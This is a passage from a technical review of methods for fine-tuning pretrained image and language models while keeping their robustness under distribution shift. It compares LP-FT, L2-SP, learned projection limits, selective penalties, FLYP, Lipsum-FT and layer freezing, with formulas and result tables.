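| Method on CIFAR-10 | Average of CIFAR-10.1 and STL (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Feature similarity |
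|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 87.5 | 74.3 | 0.68 |
| LP-FT | 86.8 | 69.2 | 0.79 |
| LP-FT with virtual adversarial training | 89.0 | 74.4 | 0.78 |
| LP-FT with uncertainty-driven perturbation | 88.5 | 70.3 | 0.78 |
| LP-FT with a soup of probes | 88.9 | 70.3 | 0.78 |

The modified probes improved OOD accuracy by about two points without making the features more similar to the pretrained ones. FT also did slightly better than ordinary LP-FT in this experiment, although it changed the features more. On Living-17 and DomainNet, however, the modified methods scored within about a point of ordinary LP-FT. Simplicity bias may matter less on those datasets, or the modifications may not reduce it there. Trivedi and colleagues did not measure which features the models used on the real images.

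### The learning rate and the first layer

The remaining factor in the formula is the learning rate, η. On DomainNet, Trivedi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for FT but 0.0000003 for the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT, a thousand times smaller. They also froze the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, and report that LP-FT needed these precautions to work acceptably. Because the learning rates differ, this comparison can't show how much of LP-FT's benefit comes from the head.

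The language experiments provide a better control. On BoolQ, Tomihari and Sato used the same learning rate for FT and LP-FT, and LP-FT even took more steps because its batches were smaller. The features moved 22.3 under FT and 2.3 under LP-FT. Probing can therefore reduce feature change without a smaller learning rate, at least with Adam, the optimizer they used.

A single learning rate can also be too large for one layer and suitable for the rest. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with AdamW on several modern image networks. SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient, whereas AdamW divides each weight's step by a running measure of its gradients' size. AdamW did substantially better, especially under distribution shift. The gap was large when the gradients in the first layer, which turns patches of the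 image into vectors, were much larger than those in the rest of the network. SGD then changes the first layer too much. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, made SGD slightly better than AdamW.

If large gradients in the first layer were the main cause of lost robustness, freezing that layer should help even when the head is random, and probing should add little once it is frozen. Probing should help with both SGD and AdamW if the head were the main cause. Hwang and colleagues' experiments give some support to the gradient explanation. Their networks already had a trained head, so LP-FT made little difference, but switching from SGD to AdamW with a lower learning rate prevented most of the loss of robustness. However, they changed the optimizer and the learning rate together, and freezing the layer that had moved most made robustness worse. Freezing the first layer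 therefore corrects a particular imbalance in the gradients, and freezing does not help for every layer that changes a lot.

### A head that has to change again

The head-based explanations so far concern the head's state when fine-tuning starts. In 2026, Boursier and Flammarion challenged the idea that a good starting head is enough to prevent distortion. In their two-layer ReLU network with 20 known features, LP-FT only delayed distortion because learning the missing feature forced the head to change again. The known features changed with it.

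One can calculate the probed head's error in a simplified case with unlimited data, where the true features are at right angles and each should have weight 1. A ReLU never gives a negative output, so the outputs of two features are correlated even when their directions are unrelated. The probe uses this correlation to partly make up for the missing feature. If the untrained neuron points in an unrelated direction, the probe gives each of the 20 known features a weight of 1 + 1/(20 + π), or about 1.04. These weights must return to 1 as the network learns the missing feature.

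Test performance suffered from very small changes in the known features, which still had a cosine similarity of about 99.7% with their original directions. LP-FT's test error was lowest around epoch 160 of 5,000, before the network had properly learned the missing feature. It partly learned that feature later, but by then distortion of the known features had made the model worse overall. Stopping early would therefore have preserved the known features but kept the network from properly learning the missing one.

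Two-timescale training solves this by making the head learn much faster than the feature extractor. In the experiment, the head's learning rate was 0.01 and the hidden layer's was 0.00001, so the head could readjust before the features changed much.

In the theoretical limit where the head adapts instantly, each hidden neuron's weight vector keeps its length and only turns, at a speed inversely proportional to the square of that length. The unused neuron's vector started about a thousand times shorter than the others, so for gradients of the same size it would turn about a million times faster. The neuron could learn the missing feature while the known features barely changed. This protection depends on pretraining leaving unused neurons with very small weights.

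An L2-SP penalty on the hidden layer also prevented most of the distortion, since a neuron with very small weights can turn in any direction without moving far from its starting point. Penalizing the head as well made the results much worse, because the head weight on the new neuron has to grow.

The challenge is weaker when the network is actually pretrained. Boursier and Flammarion pretrained a network of 100 neurons on 20 features, then fine-tuned it on 10 of those features and a new one, using 8,000 examples. Two-timescale training and L2-SP again caused little distortion. LP-FT did distort the features, but less than full fine-tuning.

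Under this account, LP-FT should lose its advantage as training continues, particularly when a task requires new features. Existing image experiments are inconclusive. Kumar and colleagues found that features moved far less after LP-FT than after FT, but good pretrained features or a small learning rate could explain that. On Living-17, LP-FT beat fine-tuning that used a higher learning rate for the head, but that rate was only ten times that of the other layers, compared with a thousand times in Boursier and Flammarion's experiment.

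### The scale of the weights

Whether fine-tuning reuses pretrained features or refines them also depends on how large the weights were before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study this in a diagonal linear network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. Each input dimension d has a hidden weight w_d and an output weight v_d, and their product β_d is the dimension's effect on the output. (The full network subtracts a second product so that β_d can change sign.) After pretraining, the researchers keep the hidden weights but reset all the output weights to a fixed size γ.

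When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient flow chooses the set with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty for using each dimension depends on its hidden weight. Pretraining enlarges the hidden weights of the dimensions it uses, which can reduce the penalty for using them again. The size of this effect depends on the initial scale.

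| Scale of the weights | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All weights very large before pretraining, or a very large reset head | Pretraining has almost no influence on which dimensions the network uses |
| Small weights overall, with the hidden layer larger than the output layer | The network reuses pretrained dimensions with little refinement |
| Small weights overall, with the hidden layer somewhat smaller | The network reuses pretrained dimensions but can also select a few of them |
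| Hidden layer extremely small relative to the output layer, with a small reset head | The network selects a few dimensions, whether or not pretraining used them |

No scale maximizes both the preference for pretrained dimensions and the preference for using only a few, so the best compromise depends on the task. Strong reuse is best when fine-tuning needs the same dimensions as pretraining, but when it needs only a small subset of them, the network does better if it can also drop the rest.

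To test this in an ordinary image network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the weights of the earlier layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while enlarging all the weights reduced it. Shrinking the head's weights before fine-tuning helped when the number of examples was moderate. The settings that helped also made features in the last part of the network occupy fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, mostly ones the pretrained features already used. Features can therefore change considerably during fine-tuning and still build on those learned in pretraining.

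A small head helped in Anguita and colleagues' experiment, whereas Tomihari and Sato consider a large head an advantage. A large head reduces feature learning in both studies, but they differ on whether more feature learning benefits the new task. Anguita and colleagues also used no probing and no distribution shift, so their experiment does not test whether LP-FT needs a large head to be robust.

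### Which accounts are compatible

The near-optimal head, the initial error, the size of the head and the learning rate affect different factors in the same formula, and ordinary LP-FT usually changes all of them, so they are not really rival mechanisms. The experiments do rule out initial error as the only cause, because enlarging a random head reduces feature change. They also rule out the learning rate as the only cause, because features moved far less on BoolQ at the same rate. Large gradients in one layer can cause additional damage that probing the head does not prevent.

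Simplicity bias is compatible with all of these, since it concerns which features the head uses, not how far those features move. But it conflicts with the assumption that preserving good features is enough for robustness. Boursier and Flammarion's result conflicts with a different assumption, that a head which is good at the start will stay good while the network learns. Both objections can be right, but they need different remedies. A better probe could help with simplicity bias, but it cannot give the right final weights to features the network has not yet learned.

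The explanations differ most on how much the features should change. If the pretrained features are perfect, they should not change at all, and probing should continue until the head converges. If they fit the task less well, Ren and colleagues' results favour a shorter probe. If the task needs new features, theory better supports giving the head a higher learning rate than the features throughout training. However, no one has tested whether this outperforms LP-FT under distribution shift at the learning-rate ratios Boursier and Flammarion used.

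## Penalties that hold a model near its pretrained state

Probing first limits feature change indirectly, through the head that fine-tuning starts from. A penalty limits change directly, by adding a cost for moving away from the pretrained model. The simplest one, L2-SP, minimizes

L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where L is the loss on the fine-tuning data, θ the current weights, θ₀ the pretrained weights and λ the strength of the penalty. (SP stands for "starting point".) Ordinary weight decay, which most training recipes include, uses λ‖θ‖² and so pulls every weight towards zero. In fine-tuning, that means pulling the model away from what it learned in pretraining.

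*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) recommended L2-SP as the standard baseline for fine-tuning, but with ordinary weight decay on the new head, since it has no pretrained weights to stay near.

Suppose a model has a single weight and the loss h(θ − θ\*)². Here θ\* is the weight that best fits the fine-tuning data, and h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Setting the derivative of the penalized loss to zero gives h(θ − θ\*) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0, and therefore

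θ = (hθ\* + λθ₀)/(h + λ).

The solution is θ\* when λ = 0, halfway between θ\* and θ₀ when λ = h, and close to θ₀ when λ is very large. With weight decay, the solution is hθ\*/(h + λ), which doesn't depend on θ₀.

With many weights, the same formula holds along each principal direction of the loss's curvature, as long as the loss is roughly quadratic. If λ = 1, the model moves 90% of the way to θ\* in a direction with h = 9, but only 9% of the way in one with h = 0.1. L2-SP therefore allows changes that greatly reduce the fine-tuning loss and prevents most others. If h = 0, the fine-tuning data contain no information about that direction, so L2-SP keeps the pretrained value, whereas weight decay shrinks it to zero.

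### Transfer, forgetting and Fisher information

Li and colleagues pretrained image networks on ImageNet or on Places 365, a collection of scenes, and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets. They measured accuracy on the new task and then, with the original head put back, the accuracy lost on the pretraining task. The last column for each measure shows a weighted version of L2-SP.

| New task | Accuracy (%): weight decay | L2-SP | Weighted | Points lost on old task: weight decay | L2-SP | Weighted |
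|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

L2-SP helped on both measures, and on Caltech 256 it helped the new task more when there was less data. Freezing the first layers improved the runs with weight decay, but they never performed as well as L2-SP, no matter how many layers were frozen.

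*Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirms L2-SP's benefit on Caltech but reports that L2-SP did worse than weight decay on datasets unlike ImageNet. On those datasets, using L2-SP in the lower layers and weight decay in the upper ones usually gave the best results. Neither study tested accuracy under distribution shift.

The weighted version comes from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues developed in 2017 for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Its penalty is

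λ Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)²,

where Fⱼ is the Fisher information of weight j, a measure of how much the pretrained network's predictions depend on that weight. To estimate it, one runs pretraining images through the network and calculates how the log-probability of each class changes with the weight. One then squares these derivatives and averages them, counting each class in proportion to its predicted probability. In the one-weight example, λ simply becomes λF. A weight that hardly affects the old predictions can move freely.

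In the table, this weighting reduced forgetting by about half a point and did not improve performance on the new task. It also requires pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released for CLIP.

### A learned limit for each layer

A single λ treats all layers alike. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, instead allow each layer to move at most a distance γ from its pretrained weights. If a layer goes further, projection brings it straight back to the limit:

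θ̃ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀)/max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ).

The vision transformer they used has 154 groups of weights, far too many to choose the limits by hand. The method learns them during training:

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on the training data.
2. Hold the new weights fixed and adjust the limits by gradient descent, using the projected model's loss on validation data.
3. Project each layer to its new limit.

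The second step needs separate data because looser limits would almost always reduce the training loss. This separate data is in-distribution, so the method uses no data from the shifted distribution.

Tian and colleagues support the idea with an error bound for a linear model. One part of the bound shrinks as the model moves towards the fine-tuned weights, and another, for inputs outside the span of the training inputs, grows with the distance moved. But gradient descent on a one-layer linear model never changes the component of the weights outside that span. The second part is therefore too pessimistic in this case, and the bound doesn't show that projection would help.

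The experiments are more convincing. The DomainNet runs used a CLIP ResNet-50 fine-tuned on photographs and tested on four other styles. The ImageNet runs used a CLIP ViT-B, with OOD accuracy averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. (The models chose among all 1,000 classes, which lowers the scores on the first two.)

| Method | DomainNet, ID (%) | DomainNet, OOD (%) | ImageNet, ID (%) | ImageNet, OOD (%) |
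|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 80.9 | 34.2 | 84.2 | 40.6 |
| L2-SP | 82.1 | 38.3 | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| LP-FT | 80.8 | 36.8 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| Learned limits | 83.6 | 39.7 | 84.2 | 48.6 |
| Learned limits, tightened | – | – | 82.4 | 51.4 |
| WiSE-FT | – | – | 82.1 | 50.7 |

On DomainNet, plain L2-SP achieved about three-quarters of the OOD gain. On ImageNet it achieved none, while the learned limits added eight points. However, the ImageNet runs applied the projection only once, after training, which is the same as averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights with a different ratio for each layer. The ImageNet result is therefore evidence for this form of weight averaging, not for constraining a model during training.

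The learned limits were tighter in the lower layers, which fits the common view that these layers compute more general features. They were also tighter when data were scarce. With a tenth of the DomainNet photographs, the method reached 30.4% OOD accuracy, compared with 23.0% for L2-SP and 19.1% for plain fine-tuning.

### Penalties that act only some of the time

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP fails because it restrains every layer at every step. A strong penalty then prevents the model from fitting the new data, and a weak one does too little. Their alternative, selective projection decay, works layer by layer:

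1. Compute the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss and take the optimizer's usual step.
2. Check the sign of −gᵀ(θ − θ₀), using the weights from before the step. If it is positive, moving further from θ₀ still reduces the loss, so leave the layer alone.
3. If it is negative, move the layer back towards θ₀ by a fraction λr of its distance, where r is the share of that distance added by the latest step.

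The third step matters because optimizers such as Adam have momentum, so a layer can keep moving away from θ₀ after its gradient has reversed. Setting λ = 1 returns the layer to its previous distance from θ₀, and a larger λ can bring it closer than that.

To compare the two penalties, they fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet's clip art at many values of λ and tested it on four other styles.

| Penalty | Distance from θ₀ | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
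|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP, moderate | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP, strong | 0.18 | 73.8 | 39.4 |
| L2-SP, strongest | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| Selective, moderate | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| Selective, strongest | 0.31 | 81.2 | 45.7 |

At the same total distance from the pretrained weights (0.34), the selective penalty gave four points more OOD accuracy. Total distance therefore can't determine robustness, even though the two were closely correlated among the selective runs.

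L2-SP may also have been at a disadvantage. CLIP's features are almost unchanged at a distance of 0.03, and a well-trained head on such features should score far above 27%. Tian and colleagues describe L2-SP as penalizing all parameters, possibly including the head, which Li and colleagues exempted. In Boursier and Flammarion's simulation, L2-SP did much worse when it penalized the head.

Directional gradient projection changes the gradient instead of the weights. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat fine-tuning as two tasks, reducing the loss and reducing the distance from θ₀. Let g be a layer's loss gradient and d = θ − θ₀. If gᵀd ≥ 0, a descent step doesn't take the layer further from θ₀, and the method leaves g as it is. If gᵀd < 0, the step would take the layer further away, so the method removes a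 fraction ω of the outward part:

g ← g − ω(gᵀd/‖d‖²)d.

With ω = 1, the layer can move sideways but not directly away from its pretrained weights. The method starts with ω = 0, so that the model can first fit the data, and then adjusts ω during training. This amounts to L2-SP with a different λ for each layer and step. On DomainNet, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, it reached 38.0% OOD accuracy, compared with 36.9% for learned limits, 36.8% for LP-FT, 36.2% for L2-SP and 34.5% for FT.

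The two selective methods act in opposite situations. Selective decay restrains a layer when its gradient step points back towards θ₀, and directional projection restrains it when the step points away. (The pseudocode for directional projection has the condition reversed, but that version would stop layers from returning to θ₀.) Yet they did about equally well with PaliGemma-3B, the model that answers questions about images. Average accuracy over the nine OOD datasets was 63.6% with selective decay, 63.5% with directional projection and 62.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Adjusting the penalty over time may help, but these results don't show when the penalty should act.

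### Distance in weights, features and outputs

These methods all measure distance in weights, which can differ greatly from the change in what a model computes. For example, a network with one feature, f(x) = vbx, might have pretrained weights v = 1 and b = 1. The table shows three possible results of fine-tuning this network, evaluated at x = 1.

| v | b | Distance in weights | Change in the feature | Change in the output |
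|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Each measure ranks the three models differently. In the first row, the layers' changes cancel out; in the second, only the head has changed; and in the third, small changes in both layers multiply. Measuring features or outputs avoids the first problem but requires inputs, which usually come from the fine-tuning data. A model can match its pretrained version on those inputs and still differ on others.

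LDIFS penalizes the squared distance between the current and pretrained features of each training image. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* to reduce forgetting of other tasks. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets, including satellite images and traffic signs. They measured forgetting by training a new linear probe on a different dataset before and after fine-tuning and comparing the accuracies.

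All six existing methods tested caused forgetting, with L2-SP causing the least. LDIFS reduced it further without lowering accuracy on the new task. LDIFS penalizes changes to features at several depths, because penalizing only the last layer's features was not effective. One possible reason is that changes in the lower layers can cancel out by the last layer for satellite images but not for other images.

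In the linear distortion theory, fine-tuning changes features only within the span of the training data, so keeping the training images' features fixed would prevent distortion completely. LDIFS is therefore a natural remedy, but Mukhoti and colleagues tested whether the features remained useful for other tasks. They did not test accuracy on the same task under distribution shift.

For language models, the usual output penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from the original ones. The penalty conflicts with the training objective, which is to make the token in the training text more likely. If the base model gives that token a probability of 0.4 and the penalty has the same weight as the training loss, their sum is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives the token a probability of 0.7.

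*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by penalizing only changes among the alternatives to the token in the training text. At each position, it takes the base model's ten most likely tokens and removes the one in the training text. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, in both the base model and the current one, and penalizes the KL divergence between the two distributions.

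Suppose the base model gives two alternatives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. If fine-tuning reduces them to 0.06 and 0.04, their ratio is unchanged and the penalty is zero. If it reduces them to 0.099 and 0.001, the penalty is 1.2, because the second alternative has lost nearly all its probability. The training token can gain the same probability in both cases.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on a mixture of general instructions, code and mathematics lowered its average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge from 66.8 to 58.6 with ordinary training, to 60.3 with a penalty on the full distribution, and to 65.3 with LP-SFT. LP-SFT prevented most of the decline caused by ordinary training. These scores measure retained abilities, not robustness on a single task.

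### Penalties compared with weight averaging

Wortsman and colleagues tested whether L2-SP preserves CLIP's robustness. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with different penalty strengths, learning rates and training lengths, and plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy under distribution shift. None of these settings matched the best results of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Only other forms of weight averaging did, such as a running average of the weights during training.

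This is a more serious problem than the difficulty of choosing λ, because no value of λ was good enough. It also counts against distance as an explanation of robustness. If training finds the true minimum, an L2-SP model has the lowest possible training loss for its distance from θ₀, so a weight average at the same distance cannot have a lower loss. If distance alone determined how much robustness a model kept, averaging should therefore have no advantage.

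Wortsman and colleagues tested a penalty on the outputs when training only CLIP's head. They used distillation, which trains the model to match the zero-shot model's predictions as well as the labels. Distillation usually did slightly better than a penalty on the distance from the zero-shot head, but weight averaging matched or beat both.

What else should a method control? *The Geometry of Robustness* derives an upper bound on a model's highest error across ID, OOD and adversarial inputs, the last of which are images altered to fool the model. Besides the training error, the bound contains three main terms:

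‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2nσ²) + (σ²/2)·tr(H) + D.

The first term is the squared distance from the pretrained weights, divided by the number of training examples n and by the variance σ² of random noise in the weights. In the second, tr(H) is the total curvature of the loss, or sharpness. The third, D, measures how much the distribution of the model's features differs between kinds of input. L2-SP directly limits only the first term.

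The paper's method, GRACE, addresses all three. It trains small additions to the weights, makes the loss less sensitive to changes in them, and keeps the features of clean and adversarial images similar. The table compares CLIP ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Method | Relative distance in weights | Largest curvature (FT = 1) | Similarity of ID and OOD features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
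| WiSE-FT | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| TeCoA (adversarial training) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| GRACE | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The sharpness of the loss seems to matter mainly for adversarial inputs. WiSE-FT classified none of them correctly, while GRACE classified 22.4% correctly. Under natural shifts, TeCoA's accuracy was 38.0%, although its loss was much flatter than FT's. GRACE had the flattest loss in the table, but its accuracy was 57.0%, slightly below the zero-shot model's 57.4%.

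The other two terms are hard to separate, because the models whose weights moved least also had the most similar features. Across a larger set of methods, those that moved the weights further tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy (correlation −0.82). But several of the methods that moved them furthest used adversarial training, which could have caused both the larger distance and the lower accuracy.

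### The case for selective penalties

Wortsman and colleagues tested only a uniform penalty, so their result doesn't rule out selective ones. Tian and colleagues made the comparison in 2024 with a CLIP ViT-B fine-tuned on ImageNet. The OOD column gives the mean of the scores on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. (For FT and WiSE-FT, the averages printed in the paper differ slightly from this mean.)

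| Method | ImageNet (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| Selective projection decay | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| WiSE-FT with selective projection decay | 81.7 | 56.5 |

Making the penalty selective raised its OOD gain from almost nothing with L2-SP to four points. Weight averaging still did much better under shift but lost about three points on ImageNet. Combining the two improved on averaging alone on both measures, so a selective penalty can be worth using even when averaging is possible.

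Averaging also works only if accuracy stays high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and in 2023 Tian and colleagues found that it collapsed along that line for CLIP's ResNet-50. Averaging can also hurt when the zero-shot model is weak. Huang and colleagues turned DomainNet into a question-answering task for PaliGemma, whose OOD accuracy was 33.8% before fine-tuning and 59.6% after it. WiSE-FT lowered the fine-tuned accuracy to 52.9%, while directional projection raised it to 61.2%. A mixture closer to the fine-tuned weights would presumably have made the drop smaller, and averaging did help CLIP on iWildCam and FMoW despite poor zero-shot scores.

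Selective penalties are weaker on larger shifts. Three of PaliGemma's nine OOD datasets came from entirely different sources than the training data. On these, directional projection averaged 38.8%, only a point above ordinary fine-tuning. An older method with stricter limits on each layer reached 42.0%, but its ID accuracy was 4.5 points below ordinary fine-tuning's.

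## Keeping the pretraining loss and updating only some layers

Fine-tuning with a penalty still trains every weight. Two other options are to keep the pretraining loss, so that the model needs no new head, and to freeze most of the weights.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss

Standard fine-tuning of CLIP uses the text encoder at most for the starting head, then minimizes cross-entropy over the classes. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, keep the text encoder and the contrastive loss from pretraining. Their method, FLYP, repeats three steps:

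1. Draw a batch of labelled images and write a caption for each from its class name, such as "a photo of a lemon", using a randomly chosen template.
2. Pass the images through the image encoder f and the captions through the text encoder g, and scale each resulting vector to length one.
3. Update both encoders by gradient descent on the contrastive loss.

With sᵢⱼ = f(Iᵢ)·g(Tⱼ) for the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss is

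L = −Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] − Σᵢ log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)].

CLIP also multiplies the similarities by a learned constant. The first sum is small when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. After training, the model classifies images by the same method as the zero-shot model.

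The table compares CLIP ViT-B/16 models. FT started from the head built from class names. iWildCam scores are F1, and FMoW's OOD score is accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| FT | 81.4 | 54.8 | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
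| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

FLYP's average accuracy across all seven OOD test sets was 4.2 points higher than FT's and about the same as LP-FT's. Its ID accuracy was 1.2 points higher than LP-FT's on average.

FLYP's OOD lead over FT may partly reflect a weak baseline. Morelli and colleagues reproduce figures for four of the five ImageNet shifts, on which FLYP averages 60.6%, only 1.5 points above FT's 59.1%. If both comparisons had used the same FT model, that model would have to score about 37% on the fifth shift, ObjectNet, where the same calculation gives FLYP 59%. The two comparisons therefore probably used different FT models.

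### Why the loss might matter

FT lost four points under ImageNet's distribution shifts even though it started from a good head. FLYP differs from FT in its loss, its head and the weights it trains, so Goyal and colleagues varied each of these separately.

| Change to FLYP | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy in place of the contrastive loss, still training both encoders | 2 points lower ID and 0.6 lower OOD on iWildCam; much worse on ImageNet |
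| Text encoder frozen | 2.5 points lower ID and 1.3 lower OOD on iWildCam |
| One caption template instead of 80 | No change on ImageNet |
| Ignoring captions in the batch that repeat the image's own class | 1.3 points lower on PatchCamelyon, a two-class tumour dataset |

The first variant starts with the same head as FLYP and trains the same weights, so the loss must account for the difference, and a good head alone is not enough to match FLYP. But LP-FT matched FLYP's OOD accuracy with cross-entropy, so the evidence that the loss matters more than the head is stronger for ID accuracy than for robustness.

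The last row is surprising, because repeated captions seem to be a flaw. In a two-class batch of 256 images, about half the captions describe any given image correctly, yet the loss counts only one as right. With a single template, one can work out why this does little harm. If class c appears n_c times in the batch and s_c is the image's similarity to that class's caption, the first sum gives an image of class y the loss

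−log [exp(s_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(s_c)].

This is cross-entropy with each class weighted by its frequency in the batch, plus the constant log n_y. The repeats therefore don't push an image away from its own class. The second sum, which compares images with one another, has no counterpart in cross-entropy. It is lowest when all images of a class are equally similar to their caption, and ignoring the repeats would remove the pressure towards equal similarity. That might explain the lower accuracy, but Goyal and colleagues leave open why FLYP works.

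*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a later paper on resistance to adversarial images, points out that FLYP matches the pretraining loss but not the pretraining data, because FLYP makes its captions from class names. The 2026 paper trains on real image-caption pairs instead, and reports better adversarial robustness than standard adversarial fine-tuning on 14 datasets.

### Random text as a reference

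Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, use cross-entropy and a trainable head but keep the frozen text encoder as a reference. At each step they generate M strings of random tokens t₁, …, t_M and add the penalty

(1/2M) Σₘ [g(tₘ)·f_θ(x) − g(tₘ)·f_θ₀(x)]².

The penalty limits changes in the image's similarity to each random string. It is a weighted penalty on feature change that is zero for changes orthogonal to all the text vectors.

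Nam and colleagues developed Lipsum-FT after finding that feature distortion did not explain their results. When they fine-tuned CLIP on DomainNet photographs, the features of OOD images moved further than those of ID images, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Among existing methods, those that caused smaller changes in the similarities between images and random text kept more of their accuracy under shift.

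The OOD columns below are averages over four distribution shifts. CAR-FT, an earlier method, also uses the text encoder as a reference, but with fixed descriptions of an image's context.

| Method | DomainNet, ID (%) | DomainNet, OOD (%) | ImageNet, ID (%) | ImageNet, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 82.5 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| FT | 88.5 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 88.6 | 55.4 | 82.9 | 57.3 |
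| CAR-FT | 88.9 | 56.7 | 83.2 | 59.4 |
| Lipsum-FT | 89.0 | 59.1 | 83.3 | 62.7 |

Lipsum-FT had the best average in every column. On ImageNet, most of its OOD lead over the zero-shot model came from ImageNet-V2, and it trailed that model by two points on ImageNet-A. Using random text mattered more than the form of the penalty. Lipsum-FT beat CAR-FT by 2.7 points on DomainNet's infographics, and random text alone accounted for 2.5 of those points.

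StarFT, a 2025 method, uses FLYP's loss and also keeps the model's predictions close to the zero-shot model's on prompts that mention spurious features. A language model writes these prompts. In Morelli and colleagues' comparison, StarFT reaches 82.9% on ImageNet and averages 64.4% over four distribution shifts.

Morelli and colleagues matched this without any text during training, getting 82.8% and 64.5% with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared change in the image encoder's final features. The pretraining loss therefore isn't necessary for this level of robustness. Mukhoti and colleagues had found that penalizing only the last layer's features did not work, but they measured how much the model forgot other tasks.

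The full method, SAE-FT, first trains a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the pretrained features into many components, only a few of them active for any one image. Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken components that were already active, but a penalty discourages it from activating new ones. For example, CLIP had misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. SAE-FT corrected this by strengthening the "pirate ship" component while keeping the "schooner" one. On ImageNet, SAE-FT barely improved on the plain feature penalty. On images from iWildCam's new cameras, where the zero-shot model is weak, it scored 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty and 35.6 for FT.

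### Choosing which layers to train

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) train one block of layers and freeze the rest. They start with a model trained on a large source dataset and fine-tune it on a small labelled sample from the shifted distribution. The test data therefore come from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, unlike in the experiments above.

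| What changes | Dataset | Before (%) | All layers (%) | Best block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input: corrupted images | CIFAR-10-C | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Input: corrupted images | ImageNet-C | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Features: new subtypes | Living-17 | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Features: new subtypes | Entity-30 | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Labels: reversed order | CIFAR-Flip | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Labels: spurious feature no longer predictive | Waterbirds | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
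| Labels: spurious feature no longer predictive | CelebA | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Updating only the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes, and the last layer for changed labels. Four of the seven gains were below two points, and the advantage shrank as the fine-tuning set grew. Choosing the block also required a separate run for each one, compared on held-out data from the shifted distribution.

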